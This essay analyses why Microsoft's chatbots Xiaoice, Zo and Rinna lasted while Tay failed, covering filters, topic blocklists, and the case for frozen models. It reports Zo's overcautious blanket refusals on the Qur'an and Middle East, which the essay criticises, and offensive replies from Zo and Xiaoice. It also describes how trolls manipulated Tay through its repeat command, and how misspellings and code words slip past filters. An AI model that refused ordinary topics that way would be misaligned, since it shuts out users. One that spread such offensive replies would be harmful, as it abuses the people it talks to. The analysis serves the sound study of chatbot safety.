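Xiaoice's average conversation grew from 5 turns at its launch to 19 in the August 2015 version and 23 in the August 2016 version. In Microsoft's own user study, conversations between humans averaged 9. Xiaoice was building up its store of conversations during this period, but Microsoft was also adding images, voice and a new skill nearly every week, so it is hard to know how much the stored conversations contributed. The average was still 23 in July 2018, although the store had kept growing. The developers say this is because many of the newer skills, such as controlling smart devices, were meant to finish a task in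 as few turns as possible.

The developers used A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a system, to decide which changes to keep. In one test, they added the neural network and the unpaired database to a version that had only the paired database. Over two weeks, this raised the expected length of ordinary chats by half a turn. In another test, the skill that comments on users' pictures doubled the expected number of turns in conversations that contained images. The developers also tracked how many people used each skill and could withdraw those that did badly. In each case, users' reactions influenced the system only through the developers' decisions.

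The picture skill also learned from users' reactions more directly. Microsoft trained it on 28 million images, each with six comments rated from 0 to 2. Software assigned the 1s and 2s automatically from Xiaoice's logs, based on how many times users had followed up on a comment, and the comments rated 0 were a random sample. An insulting comment that provoked many users into answering could therefore have earned a high rating, unless a filter had removed it first.

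Longer conversations also gave Microsoft more to learn from, because each extra turn could add another pair to the store. In Zhang's interview *专访微软小冰之父*, Di Li and Xiaoice's chief architect, Zhou Li, said they hoped the bot's special relationship with people would give them distinctive, good-quality data. Sixth Tone reports that keeping users engaged improves the algorithm, which in turn attracts more users and contracts.

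### What stood between a user's words and their reuse

The response store, the neural network and the picture-commenting feature all learned from users, but the editorial replies and the rules that staff wrote for most of the task skills did not. Microsoft relied mainly on the filters and the ranking model to stop Xiaoice from passing on abuse it had learned from users.

The persona filter was probably more useful against abuse than a list of forbidden words. To design the persona for WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, the developers had studied the conversations of millions of people and excluded those who swore, bullied others or made inappropriate requests. Most of the remaining people were young women, so the developers gave Xiaoice the character of a sympathetic teenage girl. The filter could reject a racist rant that contained no forbidden words, because it would not suit that character,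 but it might accept a politely worded lie.

Even a good filter lets a lot of abuse through at this scale. If, hypothetically, 1% of the 20 million pairs collected each day had been abusive and the filters had caught 99% of those, 2,000 would still have entered the store daily. The ranking model therefore mattered as a second check, because a bad entry could reach a user only if it matched the message and scored well against hundreds of other candidates. Xiaoice also had some protection on rarely discussed topics, which are the easiest for attackers to dominate, because it could reply with a sentence from a lecture or news report instead of one supplied by a user.

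These checks could fail. According to Global Voices, when someone asked Xiaoice in 2014 about Ma Huateng, the head of the company that had just removed it from WeChat, it replied "Grass Mud Horse". This internet meme stands for an obscene insult, so a filter looking for the obscene words would have missed it. Xiaoice gave the reply so soon after its launch that the phrase may well have been in its original stock of internet conversations.

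The developers' discussion of ethics deals mostly with other dangers. They worried that people would talk to Xiaoice for too long, and set a 30-minute limit on sessions after finding one text conversation that had lasted more than 29 hours. On privacy, they warned against revealing a user's secrets to colleagues or telemarketers, but did not discuss whether Xiaoice might repeat part of one person's story to a stranger. The filter for personal information would help with names and phone numbers, but a story can identify someone without either. They said they had carefully cleaned the databases to prevent offensive replies. They did not discuss users who deliberately try to corrupt the store, and mentioned no limit on how much one person could add to it.

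They also did not say how often they refreshed the paired database, and they mention periodic updates only for a separate database of conversation topics. Shum and colleagues write that a social chatbot should keep learning from user feedback, and Spencer describes Xiaoice's learning as continuous, but neither gives an interval. If new pairs became searchable within minutes, Xiaoice was learning online from far more people than Tay ever reached. If Microsoft rebuilt the index every few months and tested it before release, Xiaoice was learning offline. In either case, staff could not have read 20 million pairs a day, so any human check must have relied on samples or on testing the finished system.

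## Why did Xiaoice and Zo last when Tay failed within a day?

Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours but kept its American successor, Zo, for almost three years. A Xiaoice app was still running in 2025, more than eleven years after the first Xiaoice launched. Xiaoice reused its users' conversations for much of that time, so reuse alone cannot explain why Tay failed so quickly. A more likely explanation is that Tay posted its replies in public, repeated whatever people dictated, and attracted an organised group that wanted to embarrass Microsoft. Xiaoice and Zo also got into trouble, however, so the comparison is only a rough one.

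### Xiaoice's removals

Xiaoice's first run was short too. Microsoft launched it on WeChat at the end of May 2014, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, removed it six days later. Tencent's stated reason was privacy, not anything the bot said. According to Global Voices, the company claimed that Xiaoice automatically collected users' birthdays, phone numbers and addresses, which Microsoft denied.

About three weeks later Microsoft brought Xiaoice back on Weibo, a Chinese counterpart to Twitter, where anyone could read its replies. After a day, a post from its account boasted of millions of exchanges. Xiaoice had also annoyed people by commenting on strangers' popular posts, so the post announced three rules. The bot would talk only to friends and followers, comment only where someone had tagged it, and not be noticeably faster or cleverer than a human.

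The rules did little good because people kept tagging Xiaoice. Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the technology company 360, complained that it was filling Weibo's comments with flirting, nonsense and insults. Xiaoice wrote about 21,000 of the more than 64,000 comments under his complaint.

The better-known removal, in August 2017, involved two bots from different companies, whose remarks are easy to confuse. *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*, a Reuters report (Li and Jourdan, 2017), separates what each bot said. BabyQ, made by the Chinese firm Turing Robot, answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. In a screenshot that Reuters could not verify, a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party!" and the bot asked whether such a corrupt and useless system could live long.

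Xiaoice's offence was milder; it said its dream was to go to America. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) repeats a Financial Times version in which Xiaoice called this its "China dream". That wording makes the remark more pointed, because the Chinese dream is a slogan of President Xi Jinping.

Tencent took both bots off its messaging service QQ, where they had been running since March, and would not tell Reuters why. It said in a statement quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* that the services would resume "after improvements". Liu, in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*, and Xu (2018), in *Programmatic Dreams*, both treat the removals as censorship. They are very probably right, given what the bots had said and that nobody has offered another reason.

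No one has traced where either bot's remarks came from, but they show how a political reply can get through a filter without containing a forbidden word. "To go to America" is a fine answer to a question about holidays, but it mocks a state slogan when the question is about the China dream. If the line came from Xiaoice's response store, it had already passed Microsoft's filters. BabyQ's "no" is even harder to filter because only the question makes it offensive.

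Microsoft did not have to shut Xiaoice down. On the Friday of that week, Reuters could still chat with a version on WeChat. When asked about Chinese politics, it replied that it was "too young to understand." It answered a question about Taiwan with "What are your dark intentions?" When asked for the size of China's population, it gave no number and said how deeply it loved the nation.

Xiaoice was already avoiding politics at least three years before it gave these answers. When Global Voices asked it about China's leaders in 2014, it claimed ignorance. Microsoft may have widened the list of subjects to avoid after the scandal.

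### Xiaoice after Microsoft

In July 2020 Microsoft spun Xiaoice off as a separate company, with former Microsoft executive Harry Shum as chairman and Di Li as chief executive. The bot still had many users. Chen (2021) interviewed a 26-year-old human resources manager in Beijing who talked to a Xiaoice character as a virtual boyfriend and considered therapy expensive and not necessarily effective.

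Chen puts the number of users at 660 million worldwide. Spencer gave the same figure nearly three years earlier, so either the total had stopped growing or people were repeating an old number.

The company's companion app, X Eva, was far smaller. It had a little over 3 million downloads, according to DoNews' *AI这一年，倒下的APP们* (2026), and stopped all services on 30 November 2025. The company cited a change in business strategy, according to a report reproduced in OECD's *AI Companion Apps Face Regulatory Crackdown and User Backlash in China* (2025). The shutdown came more than seven months before China's new rules on companion services, which took effect in July 2026 according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). But regulators had been clearing out companion apps since the June before the shutdown, so official pressure may still have played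 a part.

Di Li had already left. In a September 2026 interview with Phoenix Tech, a Chinese news outlet, Li said that he had lost a fight for control of the company in 2024, and that its main shareholder had not let the Chinese team train large language models. His account is one side of a bitter dispute, but it fits the wider picture, because a companion that relied on stored replies would have struggled to compete once ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals could write good ones from scratch.

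By 2026 most of the founding team had left. Phoenix Tech reported that Li was running a new company with seven people, whom it described as the original Xiaoice team. None of these accounts attributes Xiaoice's decline to what it learned from its users.

### Zo and Rinna

Microsoft tried again in English eight months after Tay. *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) reported the debut of Zo on 5 December 2016. Zo began on Kik and later spread to Facebook Messenger, Skype, GroupMe and Twitter, where people talked to it by private message. Its public accounts also posted on Instagram, Twitter and Facebook.

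Like Tay, Zo imitated a teenager. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who had tested Zo on and off for more than a year, described it in a 2018 Quartz article as a girl who played games, sent silly gifs and gushed about celebrities. Soon after the launch, Microsoft said Zo's longest conversation had lasted 1,229 turns over nearly ten hours.

In July 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Zo used "the same technological backbone" as Tay, though Microsoft called Zo's technology more evolved. "Backbone" could mean almost anything from a shared server to a shared response store. If the description is even roughly right, Americans went on using much of Tay's technology for years after Tay failed.

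The clearest change was that Microsoft programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion, but this worked only some of the time. Neowin quotes the conversation that got Zo into the news. When a BuzzFeed reporter typed the name of Sarah Palin, a Republican politician, Zo replied that "people can say some awful things when talking politics so i don't discuss". The reporter then asked about healthcare, and Zo answered, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent."

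This was only Zo's fourth message, and it suggests how the bot worked. Healthcare was presumably not on the list of forbidden subjects, so the question went to the ordinary reply system. That system returned a sentence about Islam, perhaps because people practise both medicine and religion. The sentence reads like something a person had typed in an online argument. If Microsoft also filtered Zo's replies for the word "Quran", the misspelling "quaran" would have got past the filter.

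Zo's other lapses were less serious. When the reporter typed only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo replied that his capture had taken years of intelligence work under more than one administration. Later that month it told Business Insider that Windows 10 was "Windows latest attempt at Spyware", a line Microsoft's own writers would not have written for it.

Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare and that it had taken action to stop them. It said it objected to them because they wouldn't encourage someone to keep talking to the bot. It also said it was pretty happy with Zo's progress and would keep it running.

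Zo lasted partly because Microsoft chose to keep it online. A company can tolerate one rude sentence about the Quran in a private chat much more easily than a stream of public tweets praising Hitler. How long a chatbot stays online therefore depends on its owner's tolerance as well as the chatbot's behaviour.

Zo's caution had another drawback. Stuart-Ulin complained in Quartz that Zo refused to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether hostile, friendly or neutral, but would discuss Christianity. A Muslim teenager who mentioned reading the Qur'an with a grandparent would have met the same refusal as someone trying to start a fight. Stuart-Ulin called Zo "politically correct to the worst possible extreme", but the uneven treatment of religions is the more serious complaint, because the bot shut out some users for talking about ordinary parts of their lives.

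The public evidence doesn't settle whether Zo learned from its users. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Zo's personality came from training data made up of publicly available conversations and some private chats. It did not say whether the private chats came from Zo's users, Tay's users or another source. It also did not say whether it added new ones after the launch.

Microsoft closed Zo gradually over six months in 2019, which makes it unlikely that the company was reacting to a scandal. Zo stopped posting publicly on 1 March and stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik by 7 March. Microsoft took it off Facebook in July and off GroupMe, its last platform, on 7 September.

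Rinna, the Japanese chatbot Microsoft launched on the messaging app LINE in 2015, is much less well documented. The new Xiaoice company took over the Japanese business in 2020 and kept the name. Rinna is useful here mainly because Microsoft released it before Tay and outside China, so the company had neither Tay's failure nor Chinese censors to guide it.

### Comparing the four bots

Within about a week of Tay's launch, Santa Clara University published a post comparing it with Xiaoice. The post assumed that users had taught Tay its racist replies, which naturally leads to the question of what stopped Chinese users from teaching Xiaoice the same things. The table leaves open whether Tay learned anything at all, and adds the other two bots.

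| | Tay | Xiaoice | Zo | Rinna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | March 2016 | May 2014 | December 2016 | 2015 |
| Lasted | 16 hours | Over 11 years, with removals | 2 years 9 months | At least until 2020 |
| Subject to Chinese censorship | No | Yes | No | No |
| Where replies appeared | Mostly in public | Both in public and in private | Mostly in private | Mostly in private |
| Filtered source text | Yes, according to Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
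| Subjects avoided | Gamergate, at least | Chinese politics | Politics and religion | Unknown |
| Known to repeat text on command | Yes | No | No | No |
| Known organised attack | Yes | No | No | No |
| Launch | Three apps together | WeChat, then Weibo | Kik, then other apps | LINE |

Four cases are too few to isolate one cause. Tay differed from Zo in where its replies appeared, which subjects it avoided, whether it repeated text on command and whether an organised group attacked it. Any of these differences, alone or in combination, could explain the different outcomes. Microsoft also made all four bots, and at least some of them shared technology, so they are more like versions of one product than four separate experiments. Zo's developers also had the advantage of having seen Tay fail.

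The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations. One long-lived bot without a certain protection is enough to refute the claim that chatbots need it to survive, and one with a certain feature is enough to refute the claim that the feature is always fatal.

### Did Chinese censorship protect Xiaoice?

Censorship is the most obvious difference between Xiaoice's surroundings and Tay's, and it could have helped Xiaoice at every stage. Microsoft built the first Xiaoice from 15 million online conversations in a country where websites and officials had already deleted much of what people wrote. Users knew that the authorities could trace them. It would have been harder to run a board like /pol/ in China, let alone use it to openly plan an attack on a popular product. Microsoft also risked losing access to a huge market if its bot said the wrong thing, so it had every reason to prepare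 evasive answers in advance. If all this failed, Tencent could take the bot down before the trouble grew.

Wang Qingrui, an internet analyst in Beijing, suggested to Li and Jourdan that the restrictions might make Chinese chatbots better. Wang said that a chatbot once had only to learn to speak, but now it also had to take account of all the authorities' rules. On this view, censorship forced Chinese developers to work out early how to control what their chatbots said, while American companies could ignore the problem until it caused them public embarrassment.

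Censorship is part of the explanation, but it did not make people polite to Xiaoice. In a July 2014 interview on Weibo, reproduced by Nautilus, a Southern Weekly journalist asked the bot why it never got angry at the many people who mocked and insulted it. Censorship did not make Xiaoice polite either, judging by Zhou's complaint the month before. Political censors care most about dissent, and a censor looking for criticism of the Communist Party would have had no special reason to remove much of what made Tay notorious in America, such as its insults to women.

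Censorship also gave Xiaoice more ways to fail. Xiaoice was removed from QQ in China for a remark equivalent to an American chatbot saying that it dreamed of moving to Canada. No American company would take down a chatbot for that. So the censorship rules may have reduced the number of bad replies while making each one that got through more likely to get the bot taken down.

Zo and Rinna both lasted for years without Chinese censorship to protect them, which weakens the argument that censorship explains why Xiaoice lasted. Zo is the better test because, like Tay, it spoke English to young Americans on Kik, GroupMe and Twitter.

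Zo lasted in America without government censorship or users who feared the police. Censorship may still have helped Xiaoice, since two bots can last for different reasons. But Zo's case suggests that the part of the censorship argument worth keeping is the list of subjects a bot won't discuss. Chinese rules more or less required such a list for Xiaoice, and Microsoft chose to give Zo one too.

### Public replies and private ones

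Tay's replies on Twitter were public, so a person who got an offensive one could share it in seconds, and others could copy the method and try to get a worse one. Most people talked to Zo and Rinna alone, so a bad reply usually reached one user, who might ignore it.

If one in a million of Xiaoice's replies had been as bad as Tay's worst tweets, then at 20 million exchanges a day it would have produced 20 such replies a day, or about 7,300 a year. At the same rate, Tay would have had about a one in ten chance of producing even one in its 96,000 tweets. A private chatbot could therefore say more terrible things in a year than Tay ever did and still have a good reputation. The long lives of Xiaoice and Zo are little evidence of how often they offended people.

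Privacy only slows the spread of a bad reply, as screenshots of the QQ bots and Zo showed. Public posting doesn't always force a bot offline, because Xiaoice survived its time on Weibo, even though it posted at enormous volume and a well-known executive complained about it in front of a large audience. But it was flirting and talking nonsense, which Microsoft could tolerate. Public posting seems to have made Tay's offensive replies much more damaging without causing them.

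A more gradual launch might have given Microsoft time to notice the "repeat after me" command before it became widely known on Twitter. Zo's start on a single app fits this idea, but Xiaoice's history does not fit it well. If the post from its own account was accurate, Xiaoice had millions of exchanges on its first day on Weibo, many times the number of tweets Tay sent in total. It had spent six days on WeChat first, which was some preparation but hardly a careful series of trials. A slow launch also helps only if the developers find and fix the fault while the audience is still small.

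### Filters and forbidden subjects

All three chatbots reportedly used filtering, so it does not clearly explain why Xiaoice and Zo outlasted Tay. Microsoft removed abusive material from Xiaoice's conversations before reusing them, and said it had cleaned and filtered the public data behind Tay. BuzzFeed News credited Zo with "vigorous filtering" while reporting the chatbot's remark about the Quran. The filters may have differed greatly in quality, but we cannot compare them because Microsoft has described only Xiaoice's in any detail, in a paper that came out more than two and a half years after Tay.

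A filter on which user conversations Tay stored would also not have blocked text that Tay repeated without storing. If most of the worst tweets were text that users had dictated, Microsoft needed to check what Tay was about to post, however carefully it chose what Tay stored.

Refusing whole subjects looks more useful. Several of Tay's best-known replies that users hadn't dictated were answers to messages that Zo's rules would probably have caught. One was "Is Ricky Gervais an atheist?", which is a question about religion. Another was about whether the Holocaust happened, which a cautious developer would put on a list of subjects to avoid. If Tay had refused to answer these questions, newspapers would have had no offensive replies to them to print.

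The same kind of rule could have stopped some of the dictation. To make Tay repeat a sentence about Hitler, a user had to include that sentence in the message. A block on forbidden subjects in incoming messages would have caught it, provided the block ran before the repeat command. Tay repeated an antisemitic remark on command just after declining to make it, so its evasive answers and the command seem to have worked separately. Trolls would soon have switched to misspellings and code words, but these take more effort and produce less shocking screenshots.

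Zo's history shows some of the limits of blocking listed topics. The method misses any subject nobody thought to list, as it did with healthcare, and it treats a person making an ordinary remark about their religion the same as a bigot. Xiaoice's refusal to state China's population is the same fault in a different political system. The method was probably still worth using for a company that wanted a light-hearted companion and no more scandals, but it was not worth it for the users it shut out.

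### The command and the people who used it

No report describes Xiaoice, Zo or Rinna as having a "repeat after me" command like Tay's. For Zo, the lack of reports suggests that there was no such command. Tay's was famous by the time Zo appeared, and journalists spent the next two years trying to catch Zo behaving like Tay. Typing "repeat after me" would have been one of the first things to try, and somebody would probably have published the result if it had worked. The evidence is weaker for Xiaoice and Rinna, because people had less reason to look for such a command before March 2016.

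Zo's users were also less hostile than Tay's. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempts to corrupt Zo of the kind that Tay faced. Zo's long life therefore shows that it could cope with teenagers, bored adults and a few curious reporters, but not that it could have withstood a day of attacks from /pol/. The insults that Xiaoice received in 2014 don't show that a bot could withstand such an attack either, because they came from many people acting separately, not from a group sharing instructions.

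If Russell Thomas's reconstruction of the day is right, /pol/'s users had no real success with Tay until someone found the command that made it repeat dictated sentences. The command would have been harmless with a friendlier crowd. Twitter gave these users a reason to use it, because the sentences appeared on a public page under the name of a Microsoft product.

These causes probably depended on one another. Perhaps nobody organised an attack on Zo because a private chat offered no audience and Zo would not recite things on request. If so, its apparent good luck was partly a result of its design. Microsoft could have removed the command that made Tay repeat users' words in an afternoon, and Tay would very likely have lasted longer on Twitter. How much longer would have depended on the offensive replies that users had not dictated, such as the one about Ricky Gervais, and how many of them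 Microsoft would tolerate.

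## Did Tay's failure cause developers to freeze their models?

Tay made Microsoft, and some people at Google, more careful about releasing chatbots. There is much less evidence that it made anyone stop updating a model from live conversations. Developers of neural chatbots were already training them offline in 2015, before Tay, and they had good technical reasons to continue.

### What Microsoft's executives said

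Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, came closest to linking Tay with live learning in an interview with Quartz in September 2016. He said that AI had to withstand a "corpus attack", in which people pollute the text a system learns from, just as websites have to withstand floods of bogus traffic. This implies that users had corrupted the text Tay learned from, which Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), did not make clear. But he gave no details, and he was speaking just after a keynote, not presenting an engineer's findings.

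Nadella's suggested remedy was to try a bot on a different corpus first "and watch", not to freeze it. In the same interview he described a customer-service bot that passes hard questions to an employee and learns from the employee's answers. So six months after Tay, he still wanted deployed bots to learn, though from a company's own staff.

Microsoft's executives later described Tay as a general lesson in safety. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, Nadella said the episode had "really influenced our design principles" and talked about foreseeing attacks and testing systems (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, drew a lesson about cultural differences and the need for stronger safeguards (GeekWire). Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said the lesson wasn't "we should never do this again" but that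 Microsoft had to get serious about safety and ethics (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*).

Scott added that this work had reduced internal resistance to launching the new Bing, which used OpenAI's technology. If he is right, Tay helped Microsoft release a chatbot sooner. But he said this the week of the launch, when Microsoft had a strong incentive to present Tay as a mistake it had learned from.

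ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* traces Microsoft's internal AI rules to Tay's failure. Microsoft had set up an advisory ethics committee, Aether, by 2017, and in 2018 it added an Office of Responsible AI with the power to enforce policies. Most of those policies were still being piloted when the article appeared, with a full rollout expected in 2021. They cover how the company reviews AI projects, and the article doesn't mention a rule against learning from users.

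Microsoft's 2018 guidelines for conversational bots are weaker evidence of Tay's influence than they might seem. In the announcement, Microsoft (2018) credits lessons from Zo and its voice assistant, Cortana, but never mentions Tay. A VentureBeat journalist made the connection to Tay. Microsoft recommends filters for offensive text and tools for tracing errors, and says that a bot for ordering pizza should avoid race, gender, religion and politics, but it doesn't address whether bots should learn from their users. If Microsoft had concluded that live learning was what went wrong with Tay, it would probably have warned other developers in this announcement.

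Microsoft's conduct is stronger evidence. In the year the company published the guidelines, its chatbot Xiaoice was drawing about 70% of its replies from its past conversations. Whether or not Xiaoice learned online, Tay's failure had not led Microsoft to stop reusing what people said to its bots.

### Google held back a model that was already frozen

Tay mattered less than other troubles in Google's long refusal to release its chatbot Meena, later renamed LaMDA, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. The refusal is sometimes attributed to Tay, and the report says that Tay made some Google employees worry about such programs. But Google had also faced a staff revolt over military work, a public dispute over the departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and an engineer's claim that LaMDA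 was sentient. Executives also feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising business. A former product manager said Google's leaders rejected even a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

Google had trained Meena offline on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations, so freezing its weights could not have resolved the employees' worries. Google's leaders were deciding whether to let outsiders talk to the bot, not whether it should learn from them.

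AI researchers also used Tay as a warning about models that did not learn live. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) used the term "Instigator (Tay) effect" for any case in which a chatbot itself generates harmful content, and noted that language models in general share the problem. A model can pick up abuse from old text as well as from current users. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) started from the same observation that models trained on large collections of human conversation also imitate the offensive parts. Cleaning the training data helps, but Dinan and colleagues cite work showing that users can still prompt a model trained on clean data into producing toxic text.

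Security specialists did connect Tay with data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the data a model learns from. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked 28 organisations which attack on their machine-learning systems would hurt them most. Ten chose data poisoning, and six chose theft of the model, the next most common answer. The researchers wrote that poisoning came first "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay", and one financial technology firm mentioned Tay when explaining its fears about bad recommendations. Yet 22 of the 25 organisations that said whether they secured their machine-learning systems said they did not.

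Developers could have known about the danger without Tay. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) cites a 2008 description of data poisoning attacks. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) explains that these attacks matter most for continuously updated models, because an attacker can keep supplying new training data. It uses Tay as an example of a coordinated attack, but its reasoning doesn't depend on Tay.

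### Chatbots that do not fit a clean break

Most neural chatbots did not start out learning live from their users, so there was usually no live learning for developers to freeze. Dinan and colleagues trace the usual design to work published in 2015 and 2016, in which researchers trained a neural network to turn one line of conversation into the next. Later developers trained such networks on large collections of tweets, Reddit threads and film subtitles. This approach was in use before Tay launched, so Tay cannot have caused it, though it might have discouraged people from adding live learning later.

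The older kind of chatbot kept learning after Tay. SimSimi still invites its users to teach it, and Microsoft kept adding to Xiaoice's store for at least two more years. Developers of neural chatbots also kept using people's conversations. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in 2022 partly to collect conversations for later training.

The biggest change was in the technology. Cleverbot learns by adding lines to a store of responses, which takes almost no work and leaves the existing lines unchanged. A neural network can only learn permanently by changing weights that it also uses for other things. Online learning therefore became harder as developers moved from stored replies to neural networks, regardless of what they thought of Tay.

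### New training overwrites old abilities

A network trained only on new material can get much worse at what it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces the idea back to 1989. It happens because each training step looks only at the error on the new material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the step as

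$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_t)$$

where *θ* stands for the weights, *η* for the size of the step and *L_B* for the error on the new material. The error on the old material does not appear in the formula, so nothing stops it from rising.

A toy model might have two weights, *a* and *b*, both set to 1. It answers an old question by adding them, which gives the right answer, 2. Its answer to a new question is *a* alone, which should be 3. Training on the new question alone raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1, so the model now answers the old question with 4. Setting *a* to 3 and *b* to −1 would have got both right, and training on the two questions together would have found those values.

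Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new, which is called replay. A company that built its own model has the old data, but it has to pay to train on some of it again at every update. Without replay, an assistant that learned from an hour of ordinary chat could get worse at subjects that nobody had discussed, such as tax law or Greek.

Recent work has reduced forgetting but not eliminated it. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, forgetting was concentrated in the weights that produce words rarely seen in the new text. Changing one setting in the training procedure for the model's output weights removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of the eight set-ups tested. The largest model used had 12 billion weights.

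Researchers also disagree about how permanent the damage is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the old knowledge is destroyed and can be recovered only by retraining. But *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored lost abilities. That makes the damage easier to repair, but users can get wrong answers in the meantime, so a developer would still want to test each update before releasing it.

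### Testing a model that keeps changing

Suppose safety tests take two days to run and the model updates every hour. By the time the results arrive, users are talking to a version 48 updates newer than the one tested. The developer could run a few quick checks every hour instead, but these would miss problems that take longer to find. Tay lasted only 16 hours, so a two-day test would not have finished in time.

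A model that learns live is also awkward to roll back. If it starts giving dangerous medical advice, the operator has to work out which of hundreds of hourly copies was the last good one. With separate releases, the operator can restore the previous version and compare the two.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) criticizes developers for still deploying a model as "a static artifact" that gains nothing from its use. It proposes collecting a model's experience, training the lessons into the weights, releasing the improved model and repeating the process. The paper calls this online learning, but the training happens in rounds, and a developer could test the model between them. If the developer filtered the experience and tested the model enough, this would be offline training on a faster schedule.

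Even an honest user's reaction can be a poor basis for a permanent change. Someone who says "shorter, please" might want one shorter answer, shorter answers to that kind of question, or shorter answers from now on. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes this problem of scope and notes that some user replies give no reliable basis for lasting change. Developers who wait to update a model can look for a pattern across many conversations, instead of relying on one remark as an immediate update must.

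A simpler way to give a model a new fact is to put it in the prompt. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares this method with training facts into the weights one at a time. Putting the relevant fact in the prompt avoids forgetting because no weights change. Developers who can keep a model current this way have less need to retrain it every hour.

### Cost and deletion

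Training needs much more memory than answering questions. To answer, a server commonly stores each weight in 2 bytes. To train all the weights with Adam, a widely used training method, it also has to store the latest correction to each weight, running averages of past corrections and a more precise copy of the weight, commonly 16 bytes in total. A model with 70 billion weights then needs about 1,120 gigabytes instead of 140, not counting the working memory for the text. Training on a passage also takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it, and the operator then has to copy the new weights to every server.

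Cost is probably the weakest of these reasons today. Developers can train a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, which uses far less memory. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) describes a method meant to make frequent updates cheaper by training on a handful of examples that stand in for all the data seen so far. It beat competing methods on average across five text-classification datasets, though classifying text is much easier than holding a conversation. A company that already spends billions on training could afford regular updates if it thought they were worth the risk.

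The problem of deleting private data is harder to solve with money, because removing data exactly means retraining the model, and live learning makes this worse. If a user asks for a 90-day-old chat to be deleted and the model has learned from users every day since, the operator has to go back to a copy from before that chat and repeat 90 days of training without it. Another request the next day could mean starting again. An operator who trains in separate rounds can leave out any chat whose owner objects before the next round begins. This gives companies a reason to wait before training on people's chats, though they can still train on them later.

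Forgetting, testing, cost and deletion explain why a sensible company would freeze its model, but they don't prove that any company did so for those reasons.

### Who answers for software that learns?

Tay also started an argument about responsibility. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) distinguish ordinary software from learning software, which they define as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stops changing when a company releases it, so someone there understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing after release, and probably nobody understands it that well. Its developers know before they release it that they cannot be confident about how it will behave, so "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

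Miller and colleagues conclude that these developers have extra duties to control what the software learns from at first, test it for longer, and be open about what they don't know. They also want stronger laws and review boards like those that vet experiments on people. They argue that staff should have watched Tay closely enough to keep every offensive tweet from the public. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, so this would have required a much slower bot or a much smaller audience, either of which Miller and colleagues would probably have welcomed. They accept that learning software can be released after controlled testing, and do not ask for a permanent freeze.

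*Mind the gap* (Gunkel, 2017) offers a reply by comparing Tay with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol the same month Tay was released. One of AlphaGo's creators said that its makers had "no idea what moves it will come up with". Gunkel argues that engineers build such systems to do things they cannot anticipate or fully control, so the usual rule that people answer for their tools no longer clearly applies. The idea comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), according to which it seems unfair to blame anybody for a machine's actions if nobody has enough control over them. Gunkel does not blame Tay itself, and says that calling it a moral agent would go too far.

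Gunkel is right that no engineer could have predicted Tay's exact tweets, but responsibility rarely requires that much foresight. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites, even without knowing whom it would bite. Microsoft controlled the decision to launch Tay, and it could expect strangers on Twitter to try to make the chatbot say something racist, because people had been abusing chatbots for years.

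The trolls deserve blame as well. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you*, conclude that everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for what it did, but that only Microsoft must account for it. That seems right, since only Microsoft could have tested the bot, changed it or kept it offline.

Miller and colleagues, like Gunkel, assume that Tay learned its bigotry from users. If users instead dictated most of its worst tweets through a command to repeat text, Tay is a poor example of the dangers of learning software. Microsoft also has less of an excuse, because such a command behaves the same way every time and a tester could have found it before the launch. A company that deploys a frozen model has even less of an excuse, because the model's weights don't change after testing, although a neural network can still respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar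 message.

### How much of the change Tay explains

There is good evidence that Tay influenced Microsoft's safety procedures, since several executives described its influence over seven years and nobody seems to have disputed it. Tay was probably a minor reason Google held back Meena. It may also have made more people fear data poisoning, though the main evidence is a guess by researchers who worked at Microsoft.

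Tay's failure explains very little about why today's assistants have frozen weights. If Microsoft had never launched Tay, ChatGPT would almost certainly still have been trained offline, because its developers would have faced the same problems with forgetting, testing and deletion.

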